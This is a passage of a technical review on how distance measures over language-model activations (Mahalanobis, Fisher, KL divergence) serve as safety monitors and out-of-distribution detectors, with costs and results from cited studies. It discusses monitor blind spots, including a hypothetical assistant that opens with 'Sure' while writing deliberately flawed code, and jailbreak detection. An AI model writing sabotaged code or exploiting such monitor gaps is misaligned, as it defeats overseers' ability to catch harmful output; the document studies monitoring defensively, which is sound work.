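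The path-integrated score is less impressive than it looks. With enough steps, this length equals the length of the curve that the output distribution traces as the input moves in a straight line from one prompt to the other. We should therefore expect it to correlate highly with the change between the curve's ends, though the high correlation does show that the curve is seldom indirect enough to change the ranking. Computing the length also requires running the model on both prompts, and those runs are enough to calculate the KL divergence directly, as Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge.

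A real prediction would use the metric at the original message to rank rewordings that the model has not yet processed. Across the 50 pairs of an original and one of its rewordings, this gave a correlation of 0.35 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance. On Qwen3-0.6B it gave 0.22, about the same as Euclidean distance at 0.21. Evaluating the metric at the rewording instead raised the correlation to 0.43 on GPT-2 Small and 0.61 on Qwen3-0.6B. If the same holds for activations, a monitor should compute G at each new input rather than reuse a G stored with its reference data.

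### From input vectors to hidden activations

These correlations may not carry over to a monitor that reads hidden activations. A change at the input passes through every layer, while a change at a middle layer passes through only the later ones. Activations there also already reflect much of the model's processing, so Euclidean distance between them might follow the output better than it does at the input, though Cavanagh and colleagues did not test this.

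The evidence on activations is narrower. Picozzi's 99 measurements confirm that ½δᵀGδ gives the right size for small changes inside the network, but they do not cover the larger differences between activations from different inputs.

Wang and colleagues made larger changes in a steering experiment. They pushed activations so that the model would favour a different verb form, such as "runs" over "run", until the new form reached a preset share of the probability. They then measured the unintended change as the KL divergence over all tokens unrelated to the verb form. To isolate the metric's contribution, they repeated the procedure with the identity matrix in place of G and compared cases where the new form had reached the same share.

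| Model | Layers | Unintended change with identity ÷ with G, median | Middle half of cases | Cases where G did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.82 | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8, 16 | 1.79 | 0.90 to 5.13 | 70% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6, 18 | 2.45 | 1.38 to 4.84 | 87% |

These gains are modest for a metric whose eigenvalues span six orders of magnitude. One reason is that the identity-matrix version still used the Jacobian to find the direction that raises the target verb form fastest, so the comparison measures only what G adds. The difference was not statistically significant at the deepest layers tested in the two larger models (layer 24 of Llama-3-8B and layer 27 of Qwen3-8B).

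The experiment shows that G remains useful for choosing a direction at practical step sizes. Monitoring requires an accurate measure of the size of a change, and the experiment does not show that G provides one.

### Plateaus and sudden changes

The quadratic approximation fails most clearly when the output barely responds to a growing change and then shifts abruptly. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so it starts out flat for any smooth model, and a flat start alone doesn't show a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the Euclidean distance between final-layer activations, which would rise in a straight line if there were no plateau.

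When early-layer activations of GPT-2 Small were moved in small steps, the final layer changed slowly at first, then sharply. This initial plateau was flatter around activations from real text than around random points with the same mean and covariance. The sharp change also came sooner when the movement was towards another real activation (after an average distance of about 21) than towards a random point (about 26).

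Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved an activation in a straight line from its value for one prompt to its value for another, in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was", one ending in "very" and the other in "in", the output stayed nearly constant except for one jump along the way. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "mist" and "dust", the output changed almost linearly. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and almost absent in models with random weights. They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

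A local metric can miss almost all of a change in the output distribution. In a toy example, a model chooses between two tokens whose logits differ by 5 tanh(10x − 5), where x runs from 0 at one prompt to 1 at the other. The first token's probability stays near 0.7% for most of the first half, jumps around the middle, and ends near 99.3%. The KL divergence between the output distributions at the two endpoints is 4.9 nats, but the quadratic formula at x = 0 predicts 0.0000003 nats. Averaging over both endpoints doesn't help, because the output changes just as slowly at x = 1. Even the path-integrated length comes to only 1.24 when computed in five segments, compared with a true value of 2.81.

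Cavanagh and colleagues found a milder version of this. Halfway between two prompts, the Fisher length of the same step was typically about 1.6 times its value at the ends in Qwen3-0.6B and about four times in GPT-2 Small. On 40 of the Qwen3 message families, using ten segments instead of five raised the rank correlation from 0.83 to 0.87.

A plateau would do little harm to a ranking if every direction had the same shape of response and differed only in scale. A single matrix could then still put the directions in the right order, even with the sizes wrong. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether a single matrix is enough. They rotated early-layer activations towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how far each rotation could go before the later activations changed by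 a set amount. They fitted the results with

(a/a₀)ᵖ + (b/b₀)ᵖ = 1

where a and b are the parts of the change along the two directions, and a₀ and b₀ are the amounts needed to break the plateau along each direction alone. Any distance of the form δᵀMδ, with M fixed, gives an ellipse, which means p = 2. A larger p means that the model tolerates a mixture better than it tolerates either direction alone.

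| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into interpretable parts | 2.28 |
| Directions chosen to have a large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Averaged differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
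| Random | 2.03 |

The result for contrasting prompts also held in five other models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and when the effect was measured by KL divergence. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this result as error correction, in which the network suppresses noise spread over many directions while staying responsive to meaningful ones. They note that plateaus could also reflect a more general robustness.

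The departure from p = 2 is small for a distance measure. With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two directions has to go about 5% further than an ellipse predicts before it leaves the plateau. So the mismatch between a local metric and the abrupt jump is a much larger source of error than the shape of the plateau's edge.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found the same structure in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Real activations usually lay in basins, regions where the layers pull nearby states together, with barriers between them. Crossing a barrier can have a large effect. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing the activation at a single token position into a refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

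They also generated artificial activations from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance matrix as the real ones. Pairs of these usually shared one basin. The layers also tended to shorten the artificial activations but lengthened the real ones. At the best layer of each model, this difference separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. The two groups have the same average squared Mahalanobis distance by construction, so the mean and covariance matrix leave out structure that strongly affects how the model processes a state.

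### When Mahalanobis and Fisher distance agree

Mahalanobis distance contains no information about the output, but it could still follow the output if the model were most sensitive in the directions where normal activations vary least. Suppose Σ and G have the same axes, with variance λᵢ and sensitivity gᵢ along axis i. A displacement with components yᵢ then has these squared lengths:

- Mahalanobis: the sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ
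- Fisher: the sum of gᵢyᵢ²

The two are proportional only if gᵢλᵢ, the squared Fisher length of a one-standard-deviation step along axis i, is the same for every axis. In other words, a step of one standard deviation must change the output equally in every direction.

The toy model from the start has Σ = diag(100, 1, 1) and G = diag(0.0001, 0, 0.09). A step of one standard deviation along any axis has a Mahalanobis length of 1, but the Fisher lengths of the three steps are 0.1, 0 and 0.3, so the two distances disagree. If G were diag(0.0001, 0.01, 0.01), all three Fisher lengths would be 0.1, and the two distances would rank every displacement in the same order.

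Output sensitivity might fall as variance rises, because a model predicts better if its large internal variations don't disturb the next token. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that at the final layer, the direction that matters for the predicted token lies 73° to 82° from the main axes of variance, and that high-variance directions had only a weak effect on the top tokens. But the angles are weak evidence for this pattern, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

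Other measurements suggest that variance and sensitivity are mostly unrelated. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, added noise of equal size along each principal component of GPT-2's activations. Averaged over tokens, the effect on the next-token prediction was roughly the same for all 768 components, although two of them contained 90% of the variance after the third block of layers. In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped by 4% with the 128 that best predicted the final layer's output, compared with about 3% for two random sets of that size.

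Wang and colleagues found that a few directions hold most of G's weight. This is compatible with Salfati's uniform sensitivities if the principal components don't line up with those directions. Each component would then mix many sensitive and insensitive directions, and their sensitivities would average out. Fisher distance would therefore weight the principal components about equally, while Mahalanobis distance would give far more weight to those with little variance.

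Variance and sensitivity can rise together. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the covariance of attention heads' outputs aligned with the covariance of their gradients more closely than the study's baselines did. These gradients measure how strongly a change in the outputs affects the training loss. If the alignment were perfect, Mahalanobis distance would give the least weight to the directions that affect the loss most. The result concerns individual attention heads, so it may not hold for the residual stream.

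The effect of a change on the output depends on the size of the change as well as the model's sensitivity to its direction. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, estimated the 128 directions to which the loss was most sensitive at the middle layer of several models. Removing these directions from Mistral-7B's activations changed the output by only 0.06 nats, while removing everything else changed it by several nats. This is presumably because the activations have only small components along the sensitive directions, so removing them is a small change. The pattern reversed in GPT-2 models, and for the larger models Bell estimated the directions from 200 examples, too few to identify them reliably.

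Bell also proves that states with nearly equal outputs can be far apart in Mahalanobis terms. The paper studies noise added to stored activations to protect users' privacy, and its Σ is the covariance matrix of that noise. The algebra holds for any invertible covariance matrix, including a monitor's reference covariance:

1. Let F be the Fisher metric averaged over inputs, with a small addition that makes it invertible. Let K = ½ tr(FΣ), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. To second order, K is the average KL divergence caused by variation with covariance Σ.
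2. Consider every displacement Δ whose squared Fisher length is at most ρ². To second order, none of them changes the output by more than ½ρ² nats on average.
3. The largest squared Mahalanobis length among them is ρ² divided by the smallest eigenvalue of F^(1/2) Σ F^(1/2).
4. That matrix has d eigenvalues, which add up to 2K, so the smallest is at most 2K/d. The largest squared Mahalanobis length is therefore at least ρ²d/(2K).

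For d = 4,096, K = 1 and ρ² = 0.02, some displacement changes the output by no more than about 0.01 nats but has a Mahalanobis length of at least 6.4 standard deviations (a squared length of at least 41). The longest such displacement equals this minimum only when Σ is proportional to the inverse of F, which is the condition for the two distances to agree, and is longer for any other Σ. In the toy model, a step along the second axis can have any Mahalanobis length without changing the output.

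Outputs also commonly differ widely when the distance measure shows nothing unusual. Two ordinary prompts can lead to completely different next words even though both activations are well within the normal range of Mahalanobis distance to the reference mean.

No one appears to have published a test of whether Mahalanobis distance between hidden states predicts the KL divergence between the model's outputs. Cavanagh and colleagues left Mahalanobis distance out of their experiment, and Bell's comparison of Mahalanobis and Fisher lengths was theoretical. A simple direct test could use the same 51 prompts per message, record their activations at several layers, and rank the pairs by Mahalanobis distance, with a covariance matrix estimated from separate normal text.

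### Whether a monitor should follow the output

A distance that followed the output perfectly could still be a poor safety monitor, because a large change in the next token is often harmless. In one of the bank messages, a customer reports a stolen card and asks "can you shut it down". Replacing "you" with the French "Vous" made Qwen3-0.6B answer in French. Of the message's 50 rewordings, this one changed the output distribution most, with a symmetric KL divergence of about 4 nats. The path-integrated Fisher distance ranked it second, while Euclidean distance ranked it 32nd. A bank that wanted to know which edits change the reply would prefer the Fisher ranking, but a safety monitor that flagged this edit would be raising a false alarm over a change of language.

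The models' outputs typically varied less between versions of an adversarial message, which tried to deceive the chatbot or override its instructions, than between versions of a routine request. For Qwen3-0.6B, the median of the square root of the symmetric divergence was 0.45 for adversarial messages and 0.48 for routine ones. For GPT-2 Small, the medians were 0.27 and 0.37. An output that is sensitive to changes in a message is therefore not a sign of danger. Because these figures measure differences between versions of the same message, they don't show how far an attack lies from normal traffic.

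The next token can also stay the same while the rest of the answer changes. Suppose a coding assistant begins its reply with "Sure" whether it is about to write sound code or code with a deliberate flaw. The KL divergence for the first token is then close to zero, and so is the Fisher length of a small change between the two states. The activations may already differ, because hidden states also contain information about later tokens. Zhang analyses this extra information to explain why some systems can draft several tokens at once from a single hidden state. Mahalanobis distance could detect such a difference before it appears in the text, if the difference is unusual compared with the reference data.

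One remedy is to compare distributions over whole replies. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the sum of the next-token divergences at each position, averaged over replies drawn from the first distribution. It would include the flawed code even if the first token was identical, but also every harmless difference in phrasing. An average difference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over a reply of 300 tokens, about as much as a single abrupt change in the model's output.

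## Computing time, memory and approximations

Most distances take very little computation compared with running the model. Fisher-based distance takes more, because each measurement requires another pass through the model's later layers. When a monitor can run the model on both inputs, calculating the KL divergence directly usually takes less computation, and the result is exact.

### Operations and storage

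The table is for n reference activations with d = 4,096 coordinates, stored as 32-bit numbers, from a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. The formulas leave out constant factors, but the operation counts include them and count each multiplication or addition as one operation.

| Distance | Fitting | One score | Operations per score | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, to the mean | n·d | d | 12,000 | 16 KB |
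| Per-coordinate scaling | n·d | d | 16,000 | 33 KB |
| Mahalanobis in k = 32 directions | n·d·k | k·d | 260,000 | 0.5 MB |
| Nearest neighbours, n = 1,200 | none | n·d | 15 million | 20 MB |
| Full Mahalanobis | n·d² + d³ | d² | 34 million | 67 MB |
| Fisher, one length from layer 16 | none | one derivative pass | 16 billion | none |

The inverse covariance matrix for 4,096-dimensional states has about 16.8 million entries, which take up 67 MB at four bytes each. A full Mahalanobis score needs one multiplication and one addition per entry, or about 34 million operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. Scoring every token therefore adds about 0.2% to the computation, and scoring only the last token of a 500-token prompt adds about 0.0004%.

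Some systems avoid the d² term. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a paper on planning actions in simulated control tasks, tests Tanimoto distance, a ratio built from the lengths of two vectors and their dot product. The amount of computation grows only with d, and the method needs no covariance matrix, but it ignores correlations. In a large language model, there is little reason to give up the correlations just to save 0.2%.

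Fitting also takes little computation once the activations have been collected. With ten reference activations per dimension (n = 40,960), computing the covariance matrix takes about 1.4 trillion operations, and inverting it takes far fewer. *TrustMix* (2026) points out that the matrix needs to be inverted only once per trained model. Collecting the activations takes far more computation. If each comes from a separate 500-token prompt, the model has to process 20 million tokens, which takes over 200,000 times as many operations as computing the covariance matrix. Developers can avoid nearly all of this by recording activations from traffic that the model is already processing.

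A monitor that scores every token at every layer needs a noticeable amount of memory and computing time. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a separate mean and covariance matrix for each layer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 32 matrices would use 2.1 GB and add about 7% to the operations for each token. The paper's relative version also needs a background matrix for each layer, which doubles both figures.

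The slowdown could be larger than an estimate based on the operation count. When a model generates text for a single user, its speed depends mainly on how fast the hardware can read the weights from memory. The weights take 16 GB in 16-bit numbers, so reading another 2.1 GB for every token adds about 13% to the data read.

Working in fewer directions removes most of this computation and memory use. *TrajGuard* measures distances to a benign and a malicious Gaussian within the leading principal components of eight layers. If it kept 32 components per layer, the scores would take about 2 million operations per token, or 0.013% of a forward pass, and the projections would fit in about 4 MB. Per-coordinate scaling needs even less computation and memory. The means and standard deviations for all 32 layers take up about 1 MB.

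### Measured overhead

Min and colleagues measured how much per-coordinate scaling at every layer slows a model. With their monitor running, the throughput of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B stayed within 0.1% of normal. They also compared it with LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled attacks that measures the effects of intervening on individual tokens and layers. LLMScan separated jailbreaks from normal prompts somewhat better, but took 65 to 113 times as much computing time per prompt.

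In small models, fixed overheads can take more time than the arithmetic. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* reports timings for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a laptop GPU, where a forward pass took 20.7 milliseconds and computing the anomaly score took 0.43 milliseconds. The score took about 2% as long as the forward pass, even though its few thousand operations are a negligible share of the arithmetic. Most of the 0.43 milliseconds probably went on starting the calculation and returning the result, which would take hardly any longer in a larger model. During fitting, extracting activations from 200 prompts took under 3 seconds, and finding their main direction took under 0.2 seconds.

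The distance can also be a small part of a monitor's total computation. Feng and colleagues compute Mahalanobis distance on the activations of their guard model, which processes the whole conversation. A guard with 9 billion parameters needs about 18 billion operations per token, more than the 8-billion-parameter model it would protect. If the developer already runs a guard, the distance adds almost no computation. Otherwise, most of the added computation comes from the guard's forward pass.

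### Computing a Fisher length without G

G is different for every input, and computing it exactly at d = 4,096 can take 4,096 derivative passes each time. Storing it is less of a problem, because it has the same number of entries as the covariance matrix.

A single Fisher length needs only one. Forward-mode automatic differentiation runs the model and tracks, alongside each number, how fast that number changes as the activation moves in the direction δ. The pass gives every token's probability pᵢ and the change cᵢ in its logit. From these the monitor calculates

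c̄ = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ

δᵀGδ = Σᵢ pᵢ(cᵢ − c̄)²

In the earlier three-token example, a step of 0.1 along the first axis changes the logits by 0.1, −0.1 and 0. The average change is zero, so the squared length is (0.49 + 0.49) × 0.1² = 0.0098, the same as with the matrix.

A forward-mode pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as an ordinary pass through the same layers. Suppose the monitor reads layer 16 of 32 at the last token position, and the model has kept its attention data for the earlier positions. The later layers then process only one position, which takes about 8 billion operations for the values and another 8 billion for the derivatives. This is nearly 500 times as much arithmetic as a full Mahalanobis score, but about the same as generating one more token. Computing one Fisher length per prompt would therefore be feasible. Measuring the length to each of 1,000 reference activations would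 take as much arithmetic as generating 1,000 more tokens.

Timings from a related method suggest that a few derivative passes are practical for a model with 8 billion parameters. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) estimates a model's uncertainty by disturbing its input vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, generating a response took 12.79 seconds on average. One backward pass and one forward pass added 0.28 seconds and about 3 GB of memory, while 20 forward passes added 0.90 seconds. A backward pass needs the extra memory because it uses intermediate results from every layer it passes through.

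Computing time rises quickly when a study compares many pairs. Cavanagh and colleagues evaluated the metric at six points along the path between each of 255,000 pairs of prompts, which required about 1.5 million derivative products per model. For Qwen3-0.6B, this took about five hours on one NVIDIA A10G GPU, or 95 seconds for each message and its 50 rewordings. They say the same computation would be infeasible for frontier models.

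### Approximating G in larger models

Steering requires more than a length, because it has to solve a system of equations involving G. Wang and colleagues do this for models with 8 billion parameters without ever building the full matrix:

1. To find how a small step along v changes the last hidden state, they run the later layers from h + εv and from h − εv, with ε = 0.0001. They divide the difference between the results by 2ε, which approximates Jv. Forward-mode differentiation would need only one pass, but it conflicts with the fused routines that large models use for speed.
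2. They multiply Jv by H, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. One backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ, which completes the product Gv.
4. They compute this product for 70 random vectors. The results lie mostly along the directions that G weights most heavily, so they span a good approximation to that subspace.
5. They convert the results into 70 perpendicular unit vectors and multiply each of these by G. This gives a 70 × 70 matrix that describes G within the subspace, from which they keep the 50 leading directions.
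6. They solve the equations within those 50 directions, after adding a small multiple of the identity matrix.
7. Steering takes 30 steps. They keep the Jacobian from the starting point throughout and update only H and the target direction, at a cost of about two partial passes per step.

The 70 random vectors and 70 unit vectors require 140 products with G. Wang and colleagues estimate this at roughly 280 partial forward passes, which seems to exclude the 140 backward passes. Even with those, the total is far below the thousands of derivative passes that an exact Jacobian would need at each step. Recomputing the Jacobian at each step took about 30 times as much computation and gave less accurate results, which Wang and colleagues attribute to errors from repeated estimation.

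The 450 test cases on Llama-3-8B took 10.8 GPU-hours, or 86 seconds per case. GPT-2 Small took 188 seconds per case with the exact metric, although it has only about 124 million parameters. The larger models required at least 48 GB of GPU memory. This approach suits research and offline audits, but it is much too slow to run on every message to a chatbot.

Keeping only 1,000 tokens may be less accurate on ordinary text than on the contexts Wang and colleagues chose, in which the three most likely tokens had a combined probability of at least 70%. In the contexts Picozzi examined, the 512 most likely tokens had a combined probability of about 90% on average, and in 94% of contexts even the top 1,024 totaled less than 99%. The leading eigenvalues followed the same pattern with the full vocabulary as with the truncated one, so truncation probably affects the weaker directions most.

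Picozzi's exact method keeps every token and solves the equations by conjugate gradients, an iterative procedure that needs one product with G per iteration. Adding 1% of G's largest eigenvalue to every eigenvalue ensures that the largest is at most 101 times the smallest. In exact arithmetic, the procedure then needs at most 85 iterations to reduce the relative error in the equations to one in a million, however large d is. Each iteration still takes more computation in a larger model, and Picozzi's full solves fitted on a GPU only for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

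### Calculating the KL divergence directly

A monitor that can run both inputs can compute the exact KL divergence with one ordinary forward pass per input. A path-integrated Fisher length with five segments gives only an approximation and takes six derivative passes, about as much work as 12 ordinary forward passes.

The gap widens with the number of pairs, because the exact divergence needs only one forward pass per input. For a message and its 50 rewordings, 51 forward passes are enough to compute the exact divergence for all 1,275 pairs. The path-integrated lengths take 7,650 derivative passes, or about 300 times the computation. Cavanagh and colleagues present the path-integrated length as a way to study the model's geometry, not to save computation.

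A deployed model already calculates the output distribution for any prompt it answers. Comparing that distribution with a stored one over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens takes roughly a million operations, far fewer than a full Mahalanobis score requires. Each stored distribution is 0.6 MB, and the comparison doesn't need access to internal states.

When a steering vector or other intervention changes an activation inside the model, running the later layers from the altered activation takes one partial forward pass and gives the exact new output. Estimating the size of the output change with forward-mode differentiation through those layers takes about twice as much computation.

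### When a Fisher calculation is worth the cost

Fisher distance can save computation when one calculation replaces many runs of the model. A nine-token message to Qwen3-0.6B has about 1.4 million possible one-token substitutions. A developer could calculate the metric at the original message with about 1,024 backward passes, one for each coordinate of the last hidden state, and then score every substitution by matrix multiplication. If there were only 50 rewordings to compare, running the model on each one would take less computation.

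This saving applies only to the one-endpoint length, which gives the least accurate ranking. When Cavanagh and colleagues used it to pick the five most disruptive of 50 rewordings, an average of 1.39 of the five picks were correct on GPT-2 Small and 0.77 on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 0.5 by chance. A developer could use it to make a generous shortlist, then run the model on those candidates to get the exact divergences.

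A Fisher calculation can also help to identify which parts of the activation caused a change in the output. A KL divergence is a single number that doesn't separate their effects. Suppose δ is a sum of features aⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a feature's direction and aⱼ is how much it changed. One forward-mode pass and one backward pass give the vector Gδ. Feature j then contributes aⱼvⱼᵀGδ to the squared length, and these contributions add up to the total. Some can be negative, because features can partly cancel each other's effects.

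Picozzi tested a related measure on Pythia-410M, using features from a sparse autoencoder. In 303 trials, each removing one active feature, the Fisher estimate of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the exact KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength. Removing features one at a time and measuring the exact effect is also practical when few features are active, and this autoencoder keeps only 32 per token.

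The third use is to precompute a metric averaged over reference prompts. Scoring a new activation then takes as many operations as a full Mahalanobis score, or about 410,000 if the monitor keeps only the 50 leading directions. A developer can estimate the Fisher matrix with one backward pass per reference prompt. For each prompt, the developer samples a token from the model's own prediction and computes the gradient g of the token's log probability with respect to the activation, then averages ggᵀ over all the prompts. Like a covariance matrix, the estimate needs many samples to be accurate in thousands of dimensions.

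Picozzi's steering experiments show that such a metric can be reused on new prompts without running derivative passes on them. Updates calculated with it from four example prompts also moved the average response to eight new prompts in the intended direction, in all 24 combinations of model, objective and target size.

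## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

The best distance for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on the model, its training, and how closely those inputs resemble normal ones. Most comparisons use image classifiers rather than language models, and very few include a Fisher-based distance.

### Image classifiers

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores on two kinds of image classifier: VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. Each classifier was trained on one of four datasets of small photographs. The out-of-distribution images came from six other datasets, grouped as near, mid or far by their similarity to the training images. For each setting, the study identified the scores that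 were statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

| Foreign images | Frequent winners on VGG-13 | Frequent winners on the vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Scores based on the size of the logits | No clear pattern |
| Mid | Cosine similarity to class means, distance to decision boundaries | Reconstruction error |
| Far | Cosine similarity to class means, distance to decision boundaries, nearest neighbours | Residual length, among others |

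Reconstruction error and residual length both measure how much of an activation is left after subtracting its projection onto the main directions of the normal data. In their basic form, they are Euclidean distances within the remaining, low-variance directions. Mahalanobis distance also emphasises those directions, but it divides by their estimated variances, which are often unreliable.

Mahalanobis distance was rarely in the top group of scores. Dividing activations by their length first, as Müller and Hein recommend, improved it in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the vision transformer, but rarely enough to put it in the top group. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, however, the length-normalised version was the best score in 34% of cases, more than any other, and the plain version was best in 6%. A ranking obtained on small photographs may therefore not hold for larger models.

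Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link which scores perform best to neural collapse, a pattern common in well-trained classifiers. The features of each class shrink towards the class mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the final layer's weights line up with them. When collapse is strong, as in VGG-13, normal inputs point almost exactly along a class mean, so cosine similarity works well. Collapse was much weaker in the vision transformer, where the leftover directions were more informative. Across four training set-ups, models with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar score rankings, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70.

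These measurements need only training data, so they could help a developer choose a score without any out-of-distribution examples. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted a predictor on VGG-13 models and used it to shortlist about 8 of the 22 scores for another convolutional network, ResNet-18. The gap between the best score on each shortlist and the best score overall was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for cosine similarity to class means, the strongest fixed choice. This comparison favors the shortlists, because only the best score on each one counts. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the predictor's shortlists reduced the gap by 36% for near and mid images and 65% for far ones. On ImageNet classifiers and fine-tuned vision transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predictor's.

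Janiak and colleagues looked for features that predict when Mahalanobis distance will work. At a false positive rate of 5%, the plain distance score missed 25% of out-of-distribution images on their best model and 57% on their worst. Classification accuracy predicted this poorly, since models whose accuracies differed by more than ten percentage points could detect such images about equally well. The best predictor was the product of two properties of the normal data. These were local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many directions the data vary in around a typical point, and how steeply the variances within classes fall from the largest direction to the smallest. Detection was best when the product was close to zero, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The study compared many candidate measures on a small set of models, so the correlation may be lower on new ones.

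How well nearest-neighbour distance works also depends on how much the inputs differ from the training data. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that on an ImageNet classifier it detected images of textures well but was weaker on photographs of plants and animals, which are closer to the training data. They attribute this weakness on near-distribution images to outliers in the reference set. In the feature coordinate they examined, extreme reference values lay closer to the near-distribution images than to normal ones, which makes the near-distribution images harder to tell from normal data. Clipping each coordinate of the reference features to its typical range lowered the miss rate on near-distribution images by 5.65 percentage points. Clipping needs only normal data, so it would be easy to try on a language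 model's activations.

### Text models

Mahalanobis distance became a standard way to detect out-of-distribution text through work on assistants that must recognise requests outside their scope. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Podolskiy and colleagues achieved state-of-the-art results on this task with fine-tuned transformers.

More recently, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found little difference between Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance on easy cases. It tested both on RoBERTa fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With news articles as the out-of-distribution texts, the AUROC was 0.940 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.928 for nearest neighbours. With newsgroup posts, it was 0.927 and 0.924. Both did badly on a harder test, in which RoBERTa was trained to sort newsgroup posts by group and the out-of-distribution texts came from a Mac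 hardware group left out of training. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.514 and nearest neighbours 0.571, barely above chance.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compared the distances on two models that generate text. One summarised BBC news articles, and its out-of-distribution texts were other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. The other translated English into French, and its out-of-distribution texts included legal documents, medical texts and film subtitles. The table gives the average AUROC. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own output, and attention pooling is the method the paper proposes.

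| Activations | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Perplexity | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising, input | 0.88 | 0.80 | – | 0.99 |
| Summarising, output | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Translating, input | 0.71 | 0.71 | – | 0.75 |
| Translating, output | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Mahalanobis distance was clearly better than nearest neighbours in only one of the four rows, and nearest neighbours did slightly better on the output side of both models. Perplexity was much weaker than either distance for summaries but competitive for translations. Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that an article has more acceptable summaries than a sentence has acceptable translations, so a model can be uncertain about how to word a summary even when the article is familiar.

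The detector's pooling method mattered more than its choice between the two distances. It computed both distances from the average activation over all tokens, and averaging can hide an anomaly. Suppose each normal text has token activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while each foreign text has (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

Attention pooling learns a set of directions from normal texts. For each direction, it gives more weight to tokens whose vectors point along it, then compares the weighted average with the same average for the reference set. If every token gets equal weight and there are as many directions as coordinates, the score reduces to Mahalanobis distance. Attention pooling raised the AUROC on input activations from 0.69 to 0.97 for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the out-of-distribution texts closest to the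 training data. It had about as many parameters as the covariance matrix and was trained on 100,000 normal texts and no out-of-distribution ones.

These models are much smaller and more specialised than a modern chatbot. Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work and note that it is hard to say what would be out of distribution for them. Their training data are often secret, cover a very wide range of topics, and differ between training phases. One way around this is to define normal inputs by task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) fits a separate mean and covariance matrix to the hidden states for each task. It interprets the resulting distance as a sign of how familiar an example is, not of how confident the model is in its answer.

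A poor result can also come from a faulty benchmark. Balachandran tested a detector that applied Mahalanobis distance to a document classifier's responses to small internal disturbances, and found an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The "foreign" documents were memos, but both the classifier's training data and the reference set contained memos. After the memos were removed from both and the classifier was retrained, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC for ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's activations rose from 0.555 to 0.937. Developers who test a monitor should therefore check that the reference set contains no inputs of the kind they are calling foreign.

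### Fisher-based detectors

*IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) reports the main direct comparison between a Fisher-based detector and Mahalanobis distance. The detector, Igeood, applies Fisher–Rao distance to an image classifier in two ways.

The first score uses only the output distribution. For each class, Igeood finds a central output distribution, the one with the smallest average Fisher–Rao distance to the outputs for that class's training images. It adds up the distances from a new image's output to all the class centres and flags the image as out-of-distribution if the total is small. Suppose there are ten classes and each centre gives its own class a probability of 1. A fully confident prediction is at distance 0 from one centre and π from each of the other nine, a total of 28.3. A prediction that gives every class a probability of 0.1 is at distance 2.5 from each centre,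 a total of 25.0. The uncertain prediction has the smaller total, so this score mostly detects uncertainty.

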